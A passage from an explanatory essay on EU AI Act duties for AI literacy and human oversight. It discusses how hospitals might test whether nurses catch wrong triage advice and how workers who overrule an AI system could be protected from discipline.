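The guidance is much less demanding about results. Employers do not have to measure what their staff know, and nobody needs a certificate. An internal record of courses and other measures is enough. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* explains that the Commission keeps a collection of literacy programmes from more than 40 organisations, but that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

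Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has updated its advice for the new law. *AI literacy* confirms that the Act prescribes no standard course, external certificate or AI officer. It recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended, and regularly evaluating whether it met its objectives. The evaluation could include a test of trainees' decisions, but an attendance list and a satisfaction survey might also be accepted as an evaluation.

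The Act does not explicitly require proof that training changed behaviour. A hospital could satisfy Article 4 with evidence from the lowest level of the Kirkpatrick scale, or with a list of the people trained. Article 26 is stricter because it requires competence as well as training, but it does not specify how employers should establish competence. No authority will enforce Article 26 before December 2027, and guidance or standards could make it more demanding by then.

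National authorities have supervised Article 4 since August 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching the article, though national law may. The Commission considers penalties more likely when poor training has led to an incident. Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy could breach an employer's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. An employer may therefore learn that its training was inadequate only after a patient has been hurt.

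### A flexible duty or tested competence

The lawmakers' main argument for flexibility, set out in the reasons that accompany the Omnibus, is that strict duties do not suit every organisation and burden small ones most. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu, for example, does not need the same course as a hospital. The lawmakers add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law threatens penalties. This reason is less convincing, because the organisations that need a legal duty are those that do not already treat AI literacy as a priority.

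A better argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which course works. If the EU had required a 30-minute overview with a warning, every employer would have had to give training much like BCG's, which may have done more harm than good. Fixed content would also go out of date as models improve. Flexibility lets employers change a course that fails, but they will only know it fails if they test it.

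The case for testing competence is strongest for high-risk systems. Planted errors misled the physicians in Lahore despite their 20 hours of AI training, and an inspector could not have learned this from their attendance records. Testing would also reveal whether a course had made staff too sceptical of AI.

Testing every individual is difficult, however, because a reliable test needs many cases. Suppose each nurse faces five cases where the triage system is wrong and passes by catching at least four. A nurse who normally catches 60% of such errors would pass about a third of the time by luck, while one who catches 90% would fail about 8% of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, both rates fall to around 5%. But if only one case in ten contains an error, as might be realistic, the test needs 200 cases, which would take each nurse ten hours at three minutes per case.

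Testing the department as a whole takes much less time. If each of the sixty nurses spent an hour judging 20 cases, two of them with wrong advice, the hospital would have 120 chances to see whether nurses caught an error. It could then estimate how often the department's nurses catch errors to within about nine percentage points. The other 1,080 cases would show how often nurses rejected correct advice.

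A law could require this kind of test for high-risk systems without setting a pass mark for individuals. Employers could still choose the course, and the test would show whether it had worked. The amended Article 4 would not prevent this, because the test would measure a group's decisions without requiring employers to guarantee any one person's AI literacy. A clinic with four nurses could not get a precise result alone, so it would have to pool its results with others.

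### Protection for people who overrule an algorithm

Authority to overrule an AI system does not necessarily protect the person who exercises that authority. Articles 14 and 26 do not protect an overseer from being fired for an honest mistake, although national employment law may. The articles might also allow a rule like the one at Melissa Beebe's hospital in California, where only a physician could approve an exception to the sepsis protocol, if the hospital made physicians the overseers.

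Article 2(11) of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) allows laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which the workers will be subject. It is debatable whether this covers nurses who use a system that ranks patients. Even if it does, the article requires employers only to inform the nurses, not to get their agreement.

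In the United States, California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. The law does not protect a nurse who ignores an alert at the bedside. Other states may have passed stronger laws since then.

| Measure | Status | What it offers someone who overrules an AI |
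|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enacted, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authority for the people assigned to oversight, but no express protection from discipline |
| AI Act, Article 2(11) | Enacted | Room for better protection in national law or union agreements |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Enacted | A human decision on refusals by insurers, but no protection at the bedside |
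| Nurses' contract at Allegheny General Hospital | Agreed with the employer | AI guardrails, whose effect on an individual override depends on their wording |
| National Nurses United's call for protection from discipline | Campaign demand, not law | Nothing until a legislature or an employer adopts it |

A contract can deal with a local problem without waiting for a legislature. An invented clause for the triage nurses might read:

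"A nurse who departs from an AI recommendation, records a clinical reason and calls the responsible physician within five minutes will not face discipline for that decision, even if the recommendation proves correct."

This would reduce the risk of discipline that worried Beebe. The phone call and the written reason also limit the danger to patients when the nurse is wrong, and give the hospital a record for judging whether overrides help. A clause that protected every override without requiring a reason could encourage nurses to reject good advice. The hospital would also need to protect nurses who follow the system in good faith, because otherwise overruling it would be safer for the nurse, whatever the patient needed.
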